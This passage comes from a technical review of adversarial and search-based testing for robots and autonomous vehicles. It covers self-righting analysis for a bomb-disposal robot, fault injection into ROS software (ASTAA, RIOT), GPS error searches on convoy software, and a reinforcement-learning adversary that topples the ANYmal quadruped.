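The experiment used 30 images, with ten runs of each search. With CLIP, MetaVLM achieved a better hypervolume than random search on 16 images and a worse one on a single image. With BLIP, it did better on 11 images and worse on seven. The advantage was clearer for small changes. When MetaVLM applied only one of the six changes, BLIP's object counts changed 93 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for random search.

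Some of those changed counts may be correct. Zooming in can push an object out of the frame, and zooming was the single change that most often altered BLIP's answer. At the lowest threshold for CLIP, a one per cent change in confidence counted as a failure, though it might not change what the robot does. Yousaf and colleagues did not use a vehicle or a vehicle simulator, so the effect of these errors on a mission is unknown.

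In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) test surface ships by keeping the tested ship's route fixed and changing the routes of two ships nearby. A neural network learns by trial and error where to put their new waypoints, up to five for each ship. Its reward combines a bonus for heading towards an interception with a penalty for abrupt changes of course. This reward also balances severity against plausibility, but the researchers have to set the weights of the bonus and penalty before training.

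The network caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on. A similar network without memory of earlier observations caused collisions in 58, and one trained with a different algorithm did so in 54. An earlier version of the method, which controlled only one other ship, had produced near misses but no collisions. The comparison is weak evidence of how safe the tested software is, because Sitorus and colleagues already knew that it could respond to only one ship at a time, and attacking it with two ships confirmed that weakness.

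Simulated traffic can have smooth turns and still be unrealistic. According to *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026), few systematic methods still exist for generating many varied, dangerous encounters while preserving the characteristics of real traffic.

Sitorus and colleagues also worked only in simulation. Engineers could test routes from such searches more realistically with hardware in the loop. *Testing and Evaluation of Underwater Vehicle Using Hardware-In-The-Loop Simulation with HoloOcean* (2025) describes a setup at Brigham Young University in which a real underwater vehicle moves its control surfaces while a simulator calculates the resulting motion. The setup does not use a search, but a route from WPgen would be easy to load into it. The test could reveal delays in the real electronics and fins, although the water would still be simulated.

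## Finding the poses from which a bomb-disposal robot can right itself

The underwater searches varied a mission and recorded what the vehicle's software did. Mullins also used his sampling method on land, to find out whether a robot that has tipped over can push itself upright with its arm. He worked with Chad Kessens of the US Army Research Laboratory, who had already developed a way to analyse self-righting. The study also appeared as a journal article, *An Adaptive Sampling Approach for Evaluating Robot Self-Righting Capabilities* (Mullins, Kessens and Gupta, 2018).

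Kessens began working on the problem after training with soldiers who used robots to find roadside bombs. *I've fallen and can't get up* (Hames, 2019) reports that one soldier spent 20 minutes trying to right a robot that may have been near a bomb, then left his vehicle and fetched the robot himself.

### Stable poses and falls

A pose consists of the robot's joint angles and the orientation of its body. To find the stable poses, Kessens's program calculates the robot's convex hull, the shape a tightly stretched wrapping would form around it. Only the hull can touch flat ground, so the robot can rest only on one of the hull's faces. If the centre of mass lies above that face, the robot stays put. Otherwise it rolls onto another face.

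In their patent application *Methods for Robotic Self-Righting*, Kessens and Smith (2014) explain the method with a wheeled box that has a single arm. The arm pushes against the ground and tilts the body until the centre of mass passes the edge of the supporting face and the robot tips over. Reversing the arm returns the robot to its original position only if it has not yet tipped over.

The stable poses therefore form regions. The robot can move back and forth within a region, but it leaves by falling, and each fall goes only one way. The program represents this as a directed graph, with a node for each region and an arrow for each fall. A pose is recoverable if a chain of arrows leads from its region to the one that contains the upright pose.

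The graph also helps to choose a gentle route. Each arrow is weighted by how far the centre of mass drops. In the patent's example, where the box is one unit tall, one route to the upright pose has three falls, none greater than 0.08 units. Another has only two falls, but one is 0.99 units. Kessens and Smith prefer the route whose largest fall is smallest, because the robot carries delicate equipment.

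Small changes to the robot can greatly change the graph. On a 20-degree slope, four regions had no route to the upright pose when the arm could turn only between −90 and 180 degrees. Adding 15 degrees to the arm's range made every region recoverable.

### Sampling near the tipping points

Kessens's original program tested joint angles on a regular grid. For a robot with $m$ joints, a step of $r$ between angles and an average of $Z$ hull faces per joint setting, Mullins gives the number of poses to test as

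$$N = Z\left(\frac{\pi}{r}\right)^m$$

The bomb-disposal robot he studied had about 200 faces. With five-degree steps, the formula gives 7,200 poses for one joint, 259,200 for two and about 336 million for four. He estimated that the four-joint search would take more than a month.

His replacement treats the joint angles and the body's orientation as the testing space, so a scenario is a single pose. For each pose that the search proposes, the program does the following:

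1. It calculates the convex hull for those joint angles.
2. It rotates the robot so that the nearest face of the hull lies on the ground.
3. It simulates the robot's motion until the robot comes to rest.
4. It records the pose as stable if the robot stayed on that face. Otherwise it records where the robot ended up.

The rotation is necessary because a random orientation would almost always leave the robot balanced on a corner or an edge. It also saves time because calculating a hull is slow. For each new pose, the search instead reuses the faces from the most similar joint setting already analysed, and the rotation corrects the resulting error.

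The search then ranks the proposed poses by

$$I(X) = \alpha\,\sigma(X) + \beta\,V(X)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the variance in stability among the nearest tested poses, $V$ is the distance to the farthest of these neighbours, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. This version adds the two terms, whereas the underwater sampler multiplied them, so an isolated candidate can rank high even if its neighbours all have the same stability.

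Suppose candidate A has five stable neighbours, the farthest at a distance of 0.5, and candidate B has three stable and two unstable neighbours, the farthest at 0.05. The variance is 0 for A and 0.24 for B. Multiplying variance by distance gives 0 for A and 0.012 for B, so B ranks higher. Adding them with both weights at 1 gives 0.5 for A and 0.29 for B, so the search explores the empty area around A first. Once the largest gaps have shrunk to about 0.1, candidates like A score only about 0.1, and the search moves to candidates like B, near the boundary between stable and unstable poses.

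Adding the terms also has drawbacks. The ranking depends on the units of distance, because doubling every distance doubles one term but not the other. Multiplying the terms avoids this problem. With addition, a heavily sampled spot on a tipping point also keeps a high value, because its neighbours still have different outcomes however close together they are.

Mullins prevents the search from getting stuck there with two cut-offs. The program discards a candidate if its neighbours are already closer than a set limit, which is smaller where the neighbours' results differ and larger where they match. The search ends when no candidates remain or it reaches its maximum number of queries. The larger limit also ensures some coverage of areas that look uniform, although the search can still miss an unstable pocket smaller than that limit.

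The distance formula is questionable because it treats an arm angled 30 degrees up as identical to one angled 30 degrees down. Mullins defines the distance between two angles as the difference between their cosines, to allow for angles that wrap around, but 30 and −30 degrees have the same cosine. He doesn't discuss this problem, and his program may have used a more careful version of the formula.

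### Joining the poses into a graph

The search produces a set of tested poses, and the program works out which of them belong to the same stable region. It links two poses if they are close enough together and no third pose lies inside the sphere whose diameter is the line between them. It then removes the unstable poses, and each group that is still linked becomes a node in a graph. To draw arrows between the nodes, the program uses the unstable poses and its record of where the robot came to rest after each fall. If several falls connect the same two regions, it keeps the one with the smallest drop.

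Linking poses this way is faster than checking that the robot stays stable all the way from one pose to the next. For sample sets from robots with one, two and three joints, linking took 0.16, 1.6 and 481 seconds, while a program that checked each straight-line movement took 2.3, 33 and 2,249 seconds.

This shortcut can introduce errors. If the robot would tip over somewhere between two linked poses, the graph wrongly shows a safe, reversible movement. One false link can join two regions and make every pose in one of them appear recoverable. If the graph instead leaves out a real fall, the robot seems less capable than it is. The errors here can therefore overstate or understate the robot's ability, whereas an underwater search that misses a failure always makes the vehicle look better than it is.

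### The robots with earlier hardware tests

Mullins first tried the method on three simple robots, with one, two and three joints, that Kessens's group had already analysed. As in the earlier work, the robots could tip only forwards and backwards. The adaptive search produced the same transition graphs as the grid search with about a tenth of the queries. For the two-joint robot, the total time fell from 550 seconds to 75, a smaller reduction because the sampler itself takes computing time. The search also located the tipping points more precisely, so the falls it found were slightly gentler.

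Mullins says that earlier work had validated these graphs on hardware. Collins, Kessens and Biggs (2013) describe that work in *Proprioceptive sensing for autonomous self-righting on unknown sloped planar surfaces*. They built a modular robot that sensed only its joint angles and its own motion, and measured the sensors' errors with a motion-capture system. The robot then mapped its stable poses by experiment, and they compared this map with the one computed in advance. It also righted itself on several slopes using one, two and three joints.

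The comparison tests the map itself, so it is better evidence than seeing a robot get up. The evidence is weakest for the one-joint robot, because Mullins's model gives it a massless arm, which no real robot can have, and he describes only the two- and three-joint robots as physically built.

In *A metric for self-rightability and understanding its relationship to simple morphologies*, Kessens, Lennon and Collins (2014) compared designs by the share of poses from which a robot could right itself. They varied features such as limb length, limb mass and joint limits, and tested a case involving limb mass on a physical three-joint robot. In the later laboratory trials that Hames describes, the robot started from random poses. Kessens told Hames that the maps were "doing a pretty good job" of predicting the possible states, but Hames doesn't report how many attempts succeeded or failed.

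### The bomb-disposal robot

The Advanced Explosive Ordnance Disposal Robotic System (AEODRS) is a US Navy programme for a family of bomb-disposal robots, which must be able to right themselves. Mullins studied a model of the smallest, which a person can carry as a backpack. Its arm has five joints: two at the shoulder, one at the elbow, one at the wrist and one in the gripper. The robot could roll sideways as well as tip end over end, which the earlier software could not analyse.

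With only the joint that raises and lowers the shoulder, the robot could recover from 78 per cent of its poses. When it could also swing the shoulder from side to side, it could recover from all of them. Adding the elbow made the recovery gentler, because the robot could then reach the upright position from almost any pose with hardly any drop in its centre of mass. The wrist and gripper had almost no effect, so the search could largely ignore them, and the number of samples did not grow exponentially when Mullins included them.

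The 78 per cent doesn't measure the robot's chance of recovery in the field, because rubble, stairs and blasts would leave it in some poses far more often than others. Mullins also doesn't say whether he corrected the percentage for the fact that the sampler concentrated on tipping points.

Nobody has published a hardware check of these results. For the simple robots, Mullins could compare the adaptive graph with one from a complete grid search. For AEODRS, a grid search would have taken too long, so he only estimated how many queries it would need and had no independent graph to compare with the adaptive one.

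In Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Teams with the Army to Develop Software for Self-Righting Autonomous Robots*, Mullins says the team already knew that the robot could right itself with preprogrammed scripts, and that they now had "a validation that it could self-right from any starting position". This overstates what a simulation can show. The scripts show that the real robot can get up from some poses. The search found no pose from which the simulated robot could not right itself, but it could have missed poses that lay between the samples. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers develop software to ensure that if a military robot falls* is more careful in limiting the claim to level ground.

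### Slopes, weak motors and momentum

The analysis is simpler on level ground because the robot's heading has no effect. On a slope, the same arm movement may work when the robot faces uphill and fail when it faces across the hill. The original framework covered slopes. In the patent's example, the robot was no longer stable even when upright on a 40-degree slope, so it could not recover from any pose. Mullins ran AEODRS only on level ground. Kessens has named uneven terrain as the next step.

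The model also has no torque limits, which may be its most serious omission. If the robot has to support five kilograms of its weight at the end of a 60-centimetre arm, the shoulder motor must supply about 29 newton metres. If the motor can supply only 20, the robot stays down, even if the graph contains a path to upright. A weak arm might also be able to lower the robot through a stable region but not lift it back, so movements that are reversible in the graph would go only one way. The gentle three-joint recoveries may depend the most on unlimited torque, because the arm has to carry the robot most of the way round instead of letting it fall.

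Friction matters too, because an arm that slips cannot push. Kessens and Smith list torque limits and friction as possible additions to their method.

The analysis is also quasi-static: it judges stability as if the robot moved too slowly for momentum to matter. Kessens and Smith warn that a falling robot may roll past its predicted resting place. They suggest multiplying the energy of the fall by a coefficient of restitution, to allow for losses on impact, and checking whether enough remains to carry the robot over the next edge. If the centre of mass drops ten centimetres and half the energy remains, the robot could roll over an edge that requires the centre of mass to rise by less than five centimetres. Mullins used a coefficient of 1, which normally means that an impact loses no energy. He doesn't explain how this fits with a quasi-static model, or how the simulated robot came to rest.

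Momentum can also help a robot right itself. *Robotic Uses of Tails* (Kessens and Lennon, 2015) suggests swinging a tail to recover from poses where slow movements fail. A quick enough swing of the arm might therefore right the robot from some of the 22 per cent of poses that were unrecoverable with one joint.

### A search for abilities

This search is adversarial only in the weak sense that it includes awkward starting poses. It doesn't change the ground, disable a motor or look for the pose that is hardest to escape. It queries a model of the robot's body, so it doesn't test the control software. A failure here is a region with no route to the upright pose, which the program can identify only after it has built the whole graph. The instability that the search looks for isn't a failure, because a robot often needs to fall in the right direction to get up.

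The result is still useful to someone buying or designing a robot. In an earlier two-dimensional analysis of the PackBot, a widely used military robot, Kessens and Smith found that it could right itself on a five-degree slope from any pose except lying on its side. A designer who knows this can add a joint or change the shape of the body.

Testing the AEODRS results on hardware would also carry less risk than the trials at Keyport, because a robot that fails to get up stays where it is until someone collects it. Testers could start with the poses that need the most torque and with pairs of poses on either side of a tipping point, then repeat them all on a slope.

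## Corrupted data in ground-vehicle software

The self-righting search tested a model of a robot's body. Other ground-vehicle tests target the control software by corrupting the data it receives. The route and obstacles can stay the same while the software receives an impossible speed, a map with a negative width or a position that is a few metres off.

Such tests are practical because most robot software consists of separate programs that exchange messages. One program estimates the robot's speed, another builds a map, and another plans the route. Many robots pass these messages through the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source collection of libraries and tools. A tester can place an extra program between a sender and a receiver to change messages in transit.

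### Intercepting messages in a running robot

Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center built a tool of this kind called ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures). The US Defense Department centre that funded RAPT also funded it. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes five years of tests on 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms, and vehicles for land, sea and air.

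ASTAA takes its bad values from a dictionary that began with Ballista, an earlier Carnegie Mellon project on operating systems and other conventional software. The dictionary contains values that often break programs, such as −1, the largest possible integer and NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0). Ballista tested 30 systems and found a failure rate above 10 per cent in most of them. It also found 57 functions that could each crash a whole operating system after a single call with invalid values.

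Ballista called one function at a time, which rarely works on a robot. A route planner may ignore other input until it has received a map and a goal, and a steering controller needs continuous feedback on how the robot has moved. ASTAA therefore lets the robot or its simulator run normally and changes only selected messages. Each test is a list of rules of the form "in all messages of this type, between these two times, set this field to this value". The start and end times are random. ASTAA does not use earlier results to choose later tests, so it is closer to random testing than to the genetic and boundary searches.

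A monitor then checks for crashes, programs that stop responding, and violations of safety rules. The rules come from the system's documentation. One is that the robot must not move while its emergency stop is engaged. These rules matter because a vehicle may stop if its software crashes, but one that exceeds its speed limit keeps moving.

One robot kept accelerating when its speed reading was NaN. Its software slowed the robot only if the current speed was higher than the limit, and any such comparison with NaN is false. A programmer can prevent this by reversing the test, so that the robot slows down unless its speed is confirmed to be below the limit.

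### What the tests found

ASTAA found hundreds of bugs. Hutchison and colleagues could publish an analysis of just over 150 of them, from 11 projects, because some project owners did not allow them to disclose results, even in aggregate. They do not report what share of tests ended in failure, which would be the method's success rate.

Most of the bugs were easy to trigger. One bad value in one field was enough to trigger 42 per cent of them, and another 22 per cent needed several bad fields in one message. Only 12 bugs needed repeated corruption. The method may partly explain this, since random tests find simple bugs more easily than complicated ones.

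Some bugs occurred only when 10 to 14 fields in the message met certain conditions, but normal operation had already supplied nearly all of those values. A tester who built messages from scratch would almost never find the right combination. Many bugs also depended on the robot's state. Of 133 bugs that the researchers could classify this way, 74 needed normal messages before or after the bad one. One vehicle broke its speed limit only in reverse, because its software compared a negative speed with a positive limit.

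Crashes and hangs accounted for about 69 per cent of the bugs, but many of the systems had no written safety rules for the monitor to check. In one system that had them, 64 per cent of the known bugs broke a safety rule without causing a crash or a hang, so a tester who looked only for crashes would have missed them.

Hutchison and colleagues did not compare ASTAA with another method. Most of the systems they tested were prototypes, and vehicles further along in development may have fewer such bugs, although they also found some in mature software libraries.

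### Working back from a faulty component

More than half of the ASTAA bugs came from testing one component in isolation. This is fast because it needs no vehicle or full simulator, but it leaves open whether the rest of the robot would ever send the value that caused the failure. Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, in *Robustness Inside Out Testing* (2020), present a successor called RIOT that tries to answer this. It works outwards from a component failure to the robot's external inputs in four steps:

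1. **Robustness testing.** RIOT feeds a component corrupted messages until it fails, and keeps a log of the messages.
2. **Generalisation.** It removes messages from the log for as long as the failure still occurs, identifies the fields that matter and varies them to learn a rule for when the component fails.
3. **Permeability analysis.** It changes the robot's external inputs and uses statistics to find out which of them affect those fields.
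4. **Activation.** It searches for external inputs that make the fields satisfy the rule.

The last step is a search in the same sense as the others. If $s$ is a set of external inputs, $u(s)$ the values that reach the component and $R$ the set of values that make it fail, RIOT looks for

$$\min_s \; d\big(u(s), R\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the values received and the nearest failing ones. The failure occurs when this distance reaches zero.

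Katz and colleagues demonstrate the steps on the Husky, a wheeled robot that plans and follows its own routes. Corrupted messages crashed its navigation program, and RIOT reduced a log of several thousand messages to one map update. The program crashed when the product of the update's $x$ and $y$ coordinates was negative or very large.

Suppose one destination for the robot produces an update with $x = 40$ and $y = 30$. The product turns negative only if $y$ falls by more than 30, so the distance to failure is about 30. If another destination gives $y = 10$, the distance is about 10, and the search tries more destinations like that one. These numbers are invented, but in the real search, destinations in a strip along the lower edge of the map crashed the program.

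Those destinations were ordinary ones an operator might choose. ASTAA's dictionary of strange values would not contain them, so a tester using it on the robot's external inputs would have missed the crash. Working backwards from the component found the crash because the odd value appeared only inside the software.

Katz and colleagues also estimate that random testing would need about 60,000 tests for a 90 per cent chance of hitting the strip. This implies that the strip fills only about 1/26,000 of the area from which the tester draws destinations. Since the strip measures 200 by 20 units, that area would have to be a square with sides of roughly 10,000 units. The map appears to be only about 200 units across. A tester who drew destinations only from the map would hit the strip one time in ten and would need about 22 tests for the same 90 per cent chance. The comparison therefore depends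 heavily on assuming that the random tester does not know where the map ends.

The Husky is the paper's only worked example, so readers can't tell how often RIOT succeeds in tracing a component fault to an external input. Hutchison and colleagues report only that "many" of the faults they found in isolated components were traced to the whole system.

### Faults that no real input can reach

The Husky crash shows that the procedure works, but it could not have happened on an unmodified robot. Katz and colleagues explain in a footnote that the original software ignores these map updates and uses complete maps instead. They changed the code to use the updates.

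A fault like this matters less because nothing the robot encounters in use can trigger it. Developers have limited time for repairs, so they should fix a crash that an operator can cause by choosing a destination before one that requires a message the robot never uses. For the same reason, a count of component failures is a poor measure of a vehicle's reliability.

However, whether an input can reach a fault depends on the rest of the software, which changes. The small modification to the Husky, for example, turned a harmless fault into one that a normal destination could trigger. Another team might reuse the component in a robot that sends it different messages. Failing hardware can also produce values that a working sensor never would.

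It is also hard to show that a fault is unreachable. If RIOT finds an external input that causes the failure, it gives developers a recording they can replay. If it finds none, the fault may still be reachable, because the statistics could have missed a connection or the search could have stopped too early.

Developers can also be wrong about which inputs are plausible. ASTAA once found that a robot arm could receive an unlimited negative angle and strike the robot's base. The developers dismissed the input as implausible. A few weeks later they accidentally triggered the fault on the real robot, seriously damaging an expensive tool at the end of the arm. They fixed the fault only after this accident.

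Repairing a bug may take less work than finding out whether the repair is necessary. Hutchison and colleagues judged that simple checks on individual values would have prevented 58 of the bugs, and that checking whether values agree with each other would have prevented another 40. Both kinds of check would have missed only 14. RIOT's last two steps usually need a simulator for the whole robot, while checking that a map's width is positive takes one line of code. Tracing the fault is more useful when a repair is difficult or when developers need to be convinced that it is necessary.

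### A genetic search on convoy software

Simple checks can't catch a wrong value that looks normal. A position that is one metre off is a valid number within the expected range, and it agrees with the positions before and after it if they have the same error. In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software* (2026), Hickey and Vlahopoulos used a genetic algorithm to search for harmful errors of this kind. They tested the Robotics Technology Kernel, the US Army's software for driving ground vehicles, in a simulated convoy where it drove the vehicle behind a leader that followed a set path.

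The University of Michigan researchers presented the study at MODSIM World (2026), a conference on modelling and simulation. Their algorithm aims to find severe failures, vary the tests and spread the failures evenly across types. *Elements of Unsupervised Testing for Software Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hickey, Vlahopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for an earlier version, but the convoy study may have changed them.

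In that version, severity came from a fixed table. A software crash scored 1.0, a collision 0.9, a vehicle that stopped moving 0.8, a timeout 0.6 and a successful run 0. To spread the failures evenly over these four types, each failed run also received the score

$$\left(1 - \sqrt{\left|\frac{c}{t} - 0.25\right|}\right)^{10}$$

where $t$ is the number of failures in the current generation and $c$ is the number of the same type as this one. With 20 failures, a type that occurs five times scores 1, and one that occurs six times scores only 0.08.

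The formula penalises rare failure types as much as common ones. If the 20 runs include nine collisions and one timeout, those ten runs all score about 0.003. The score therefore doesn't favour the timeout, although that type is underrepresented, and the severity table favours the collisions.

To produce varied tests, the algorithm scored each run by its average distance from every other run so far. This favours extreme values. If earlier runs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a new run at either end is on average 0.5 away from them, while one in the middle is 0.25 away. The algorithm can therefore keep adding runs at the ends even after they have become crowded. Mullins's sampler avoids this by measuring distance only to the nearest runs.

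Hickey and colleagues tried the 2024 version on a simple simulator adapted from a ROS tutorial. The algorithm set 23 values for each run, including the robot's destination, an obstacle's position and size, and the data to drop or change. It ran 20 cases in each of 15 generations. Many runs in the first generation, which was random, succeeded despite the corrupted data, but none in the last generation did. The algorithm could also have put the obstacle on the destination, the kind of invalid scenario Mullins had to discard, and the paper describes no check for this.

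Hickey and Vlahopoulos largely avoid that problem in the convoy study by comparing every run with a baseline run without injected faults. If the vehicle would have hit the obstacle anyway, the corrupted data makes little or no difference, so the run gets a low score. The score combines several measures, including how far the vehicle strays from its path, how much it exceeds its speed limit and how jerkily it moves.

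Suppose the follower strays by 1.5 metres on a winding route without faults and by 1.7 metres with them. On a straight route, it strays by 0.2 metres without faults and 1.2 metres with them. The deviation is larger on the winding route, but the faults add only 0.2 metres there, compared with 1 metre on the straight route. Comparing runs with and without faults also distinguishes a clean finish from a run that barely reaches the end, two outcomes that had the same score in the 2024 table. If the simulation varies from run to run, one fault-free run per route is not enough, because part of the difference may be due to chance.

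### Three kinds of GPS error

The convoy search used three models of bad GPS data as test inputs: position messages that stop arriving, a constant offset in the reported position, and a position error that grows with time. The algorithm chose when each error began, how long it lasted and how large it was. The follower failed in four ways: it fell too far behind the leader, ran out of time, drifted off its path or completed the route badly.

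In the last generation, offsets as small as 1.1 metres combined with drift of 0.1 metres per second were enough to cause failure. If both act in the same direction, the total error grows as the drift accumulates, from 2.1 metres after ten seconds to 7.1 metres after a minute and 31.1 metres after five minutes. The study's abstract doesn't state how long the errors lasted or what type of failure they caused, and these details matter because a follower that leaves the road after ten seconds would be much more worrying than one that finishes a little late after five minutes of drift.

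These figures also do not establish the limit of what the software can tolerate. The algorithm looked for severe and varied failures and did not try to keep the errors small, so errors smaller than 1.1 metres might also cause failures. The 2024 paper praises the Navy's 1993 genetic search for seeking failures with minimal fault activity, but does not include this among its own three objectives. An engineer could look for the limit by holding the drift and duration constant and reducing the offset until the follower completes the route normally.

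A search of this kind should also check that each injected error took effect. An error that begins after the follower has arrived can't affect the run, so the resulting success doesn't measure the software's robustness. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) made this check in *EAST*, using simulated tests of robot arms. They obtained valid evidence for 63 of the 74 combinations of task, control software and fault that they planned to test. They also recorded 82 runs in which the arm completed its task but broke a safety rule. A score based only on task completion would have counted these runs as successes.

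Hickey and Vlahopoulos report that their search found many more failure conditions than random changes to the data did, but the abstract doesn't give the number of conditions found or the number of runs for either method. This problem is common in the field. Benkendorf, Ganahl and Munaro found that published evaluations of fault-injection test generators often cannot be reproduced or compared directly (*An ISO 26262-Derived Evaluation Methodology for Automated Fault Injection Test Case Generators*, 2025).

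### Whether real vehicles fail in the same way

According to Hickey and Vlahopoulos, the failures caused by drift "resemble behaviors observed during testing under GPS position errors". The abstract gives no data to support this, and it does not state which vehicle was tested, how many tests were run, or whether they were physical or simulated.

The resemblance is plausible but may not mean much, because almost any vehicle that steers by a drifting position estimate will drift off its path. A better test would feed the position errors from a real run into the simulator and compare the simulated track with the real one. The Keyport trials also lacked this test.

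Other groups have compared simulation with physical tests more directly, and either of the following approaches would suit the convoy. LAAS's *Software testing of stand-alone systems* describes parallel tests of the Oz robot in simulation and in the field. Despite simplified physics, the simulated tests reproduced most of the failures seen in the field and revealed a previously unknown failure, which the manufacturer confirmed. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) searched for harmful sensor faults in Baidu's Apollo driving software, then checked their findings in physical experiments on a vehicle running Apollo.

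Even if the simulator matched the vehicle well, that would not show how likely the GPS errors are in use. RIOT checks whether the robot's software can pass a bad value to a component. The equivalent reachability question for the convoy is whether a GPS receiver would ever report such an error. An offset of about a metre is well within the ordinary error of an uncorrected receiver. A steady drift lasting minutes is less typical of a working receiver, and the vehicle's other sensors might expose it.

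Deliberate interference could make unusual errors more likely. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) propose adapting civilian engineering methods, including simulation-based testing, to conditions in which an adversary disrupts a system. They call for adversarial testing and trials of jamming-resistant communications in 2026 and 2027, and for validation under real operational conditions by 2030. These are plans rather than results, and the researchers' institute, fortiss in Munich, offers itself as a partner for the work.

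Searching for the worst case makes more sense against an opponent than against the weather, because an opponent may choose the most harmful error and moment. But a genetic algorithm can set an error to the second and centimetre, which a real opponent may be unable to do. The search will therefore find failures that nobody could cause, unless testers limit it to errors that real interference can produce.

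## Obstacles, pushes and false readings for a walking robot

In the convoy study, errors in the reported position made a wheeled vehicle leave its path or fall behind. A walking robot also has to keep its balance, so an error of a few degrees in its estimated tilt can make it fall over.

ANYmal is a four-legged robot that the Swiss company ANYbotics sells for inspecting industrial sites. About 200 are in use, and customers include BP and the steel manufacturer Outokumpu, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation (*Robot dog ANYmal gains momentum*). Its locomotion controller moves the legs and keeps the robot upright, and its navigation software chooses a path around obstacles. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, 2024) looked for ways to make the locomotion controller fail. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based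 Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, 2025) searched for obstacle layouts that make the navigation software fail.

### A second policy that learns to trip the robot

The ANYmal controllers that Shi and colleagues attacked are policies, in this case neural networks that turn sensor readings into leg movements. They learned to walk by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Shi and colleagues trained another policy, the adversary, in the same way but rewarded it for making the robot fail.

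The adversary can change the speed and direction commands that the robot receives, add errors to its estimate of its own orientation, and push it. It picks new values 50 times a second. The commands and orientation errors alone take six numbers each time, so a five-second attack contains 1,500 of them, compared with 18 conditions in Mullins's largest underwater mission. The adversary receives the same readings as the robot's controller and learns a rule for what to do next in each situation, rather than searching for each number separately.

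Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left(r_t - \mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}\right)\right] - \lambda \prod_i \lVert \theta_i \rVert_\infty$$

The term $\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}$ is 1 at every step in which the robot has not failed, so the adversary loses a point for each step the robot survives. The extra reward $r_t$ grows when the robot tilts, when its body shakes and when its motors exceed their torque limits. This reward guides the adversary before the adversary has caused any falls, much as the miss distance guides a search for collisions. The discount $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight, and the final term keeps the attack smooth.

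A simpler design would reward the adversary for every point the robot's controller loses. Shi and colleagues tried this, and the robot did not fall. Most of the controller's reward depends on how well the robot walks, and a fall ends the run, so the adversary can gain more by keeping the robot stumbling than by knocking it over. If the controller loses two points for each second of bad walking, a minute of stumbling earns the adversary 120 points, while a fall after one second earns it only two.

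The extra rewards mainly shorten training. The full version converged after 240 rounds, compared with 650 without the rewards for tilting and shaking and 720 without the reward for torque. The robot still fell in both reduced versions.

Shi and colleagues compared the adversary with four standard push tests on a simple controller that cannot sense the terrain. The tests used constant pushes, changing pushes, full-strength pushes and short impacts, all within the same force limits. None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the adversary caused one every time.

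One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics also had five minutes each to topple the same simulated robot with joysticks. Three managed it, and the quickest of them took 4.0 seconds on average. The adversary took 1.38 seconds, even with its reaction speed reduced and no access to the joint readings. However, it had trained against this controller, so the comparison doesn't show what an engineer who had worked with the robot for months could do.

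### Limits on the attack

The main target was a more capable controller, which a team called CERBERUS had used to win a US Defense Department competition for robots in tunnels and caves. It also senses the height of the ground around the robot. Against this controller, Shi and colleagues set the following limits:

| What the adversary changes | Largest value |
|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed commands | 0.5 metres per second |
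| Turning command | 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second |
| Error in estimated orientation | 3 degrees about each axis |
| Force on the feet | 15 newtons, about the weight of 1.5 kilograms |

The three-degree limit is based on a test in which the researchers tracked the robot with a motion-capture system as it walked on a flat indoor floor. The robot's own orientation estimate was at times wrong by almost three degrees. The researchers left the joint sensor readings unchanged because modern joint sensors have negligible errors.

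They also limited how quickly the values could change, so an orientation error needs at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to three degrees. An adversary may still learn to swing constantly between the extremes, which real errors rarely do. The last term in the formula discourages this. It multiplies together the weight sizes of all the layers in the adversary's network, and this product limits how strongly the attack can respond to a small change in the robot's state. If three layers have sizes 2, 3 and 1.5, a change can grow at most ninefold. Halving all three sizes reduces the limit to about 1.1.

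Within these limits, the adversary could not topple the robot using only commands, only orientation errors or only pushes, but any two of them together were enough. Tests that applied only one kind of disturbance at a time would therefore have missed this weakness. In simulation, the adversary also used the terrain. On stairs, it turned the robot towards an edge before attacking.

### Falls on the real robot

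Shi and colleagues could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately on hardware, so they attacked the real robot using only commands and orientation errors. On flat ground, both the simulated and the real robot lost their balance when the orientation errors reached three degrees, but stayed up when the researchers scaled the errors down to two degrees. An early stop kept the real robot from hitting the ground and being damaged.

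The two results together, like a boundary pair at Keyport, are better evidence of transfer than a fall alone. They place the real threshold for this attack between two and three degrees. Shi and colleagues don't report how often they repeated the tests, so it is unclear how reliably the robot fell at three degrees.

The researchers also injected faults by adding false orientation readings in software. The test shows how the real body and controller respond to these errors, but not whether a real orientation estimate would ever produce the same sequence of errors. The limits keep each value plausible, but the adversary also times each error to suit the robot's movements, which ordinary sensor noise does not do. Some harmful timing may still arise naturally, because orientation errors tend to grow when the robot slips or someone pushes it.

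Shi and colleagues call the risk of such failures in operation "non-negligible", but they did not measure how often similar sequences occur. They could have recorded orientation errors on many field missions and replayed them in the simulator along with the commands from those missions. If none of the recordings came close to toppling the robot, the attack would matter less for ordinary use.

### Retraining on the attacks

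To repair the controller, Shi and colleagues continued training it in simulation. In most runs they disturbed the robot at random, as in the original training, but with a probability of 5 per cent they used the adversary instead. They kept this probability low because a robot that falls too often in training can become overcautious.

They then trained new adversaries against the repaired controller and allowed orientation errors of up to five degrees. The robot stayed upright in simulation and in reality, even when an operator also pushed it. The repair did not noticeably affect how well the robot walked, changing its average speed error by less than 0.01 metres per second on flat ground, rough ground, stairs and loose stones.

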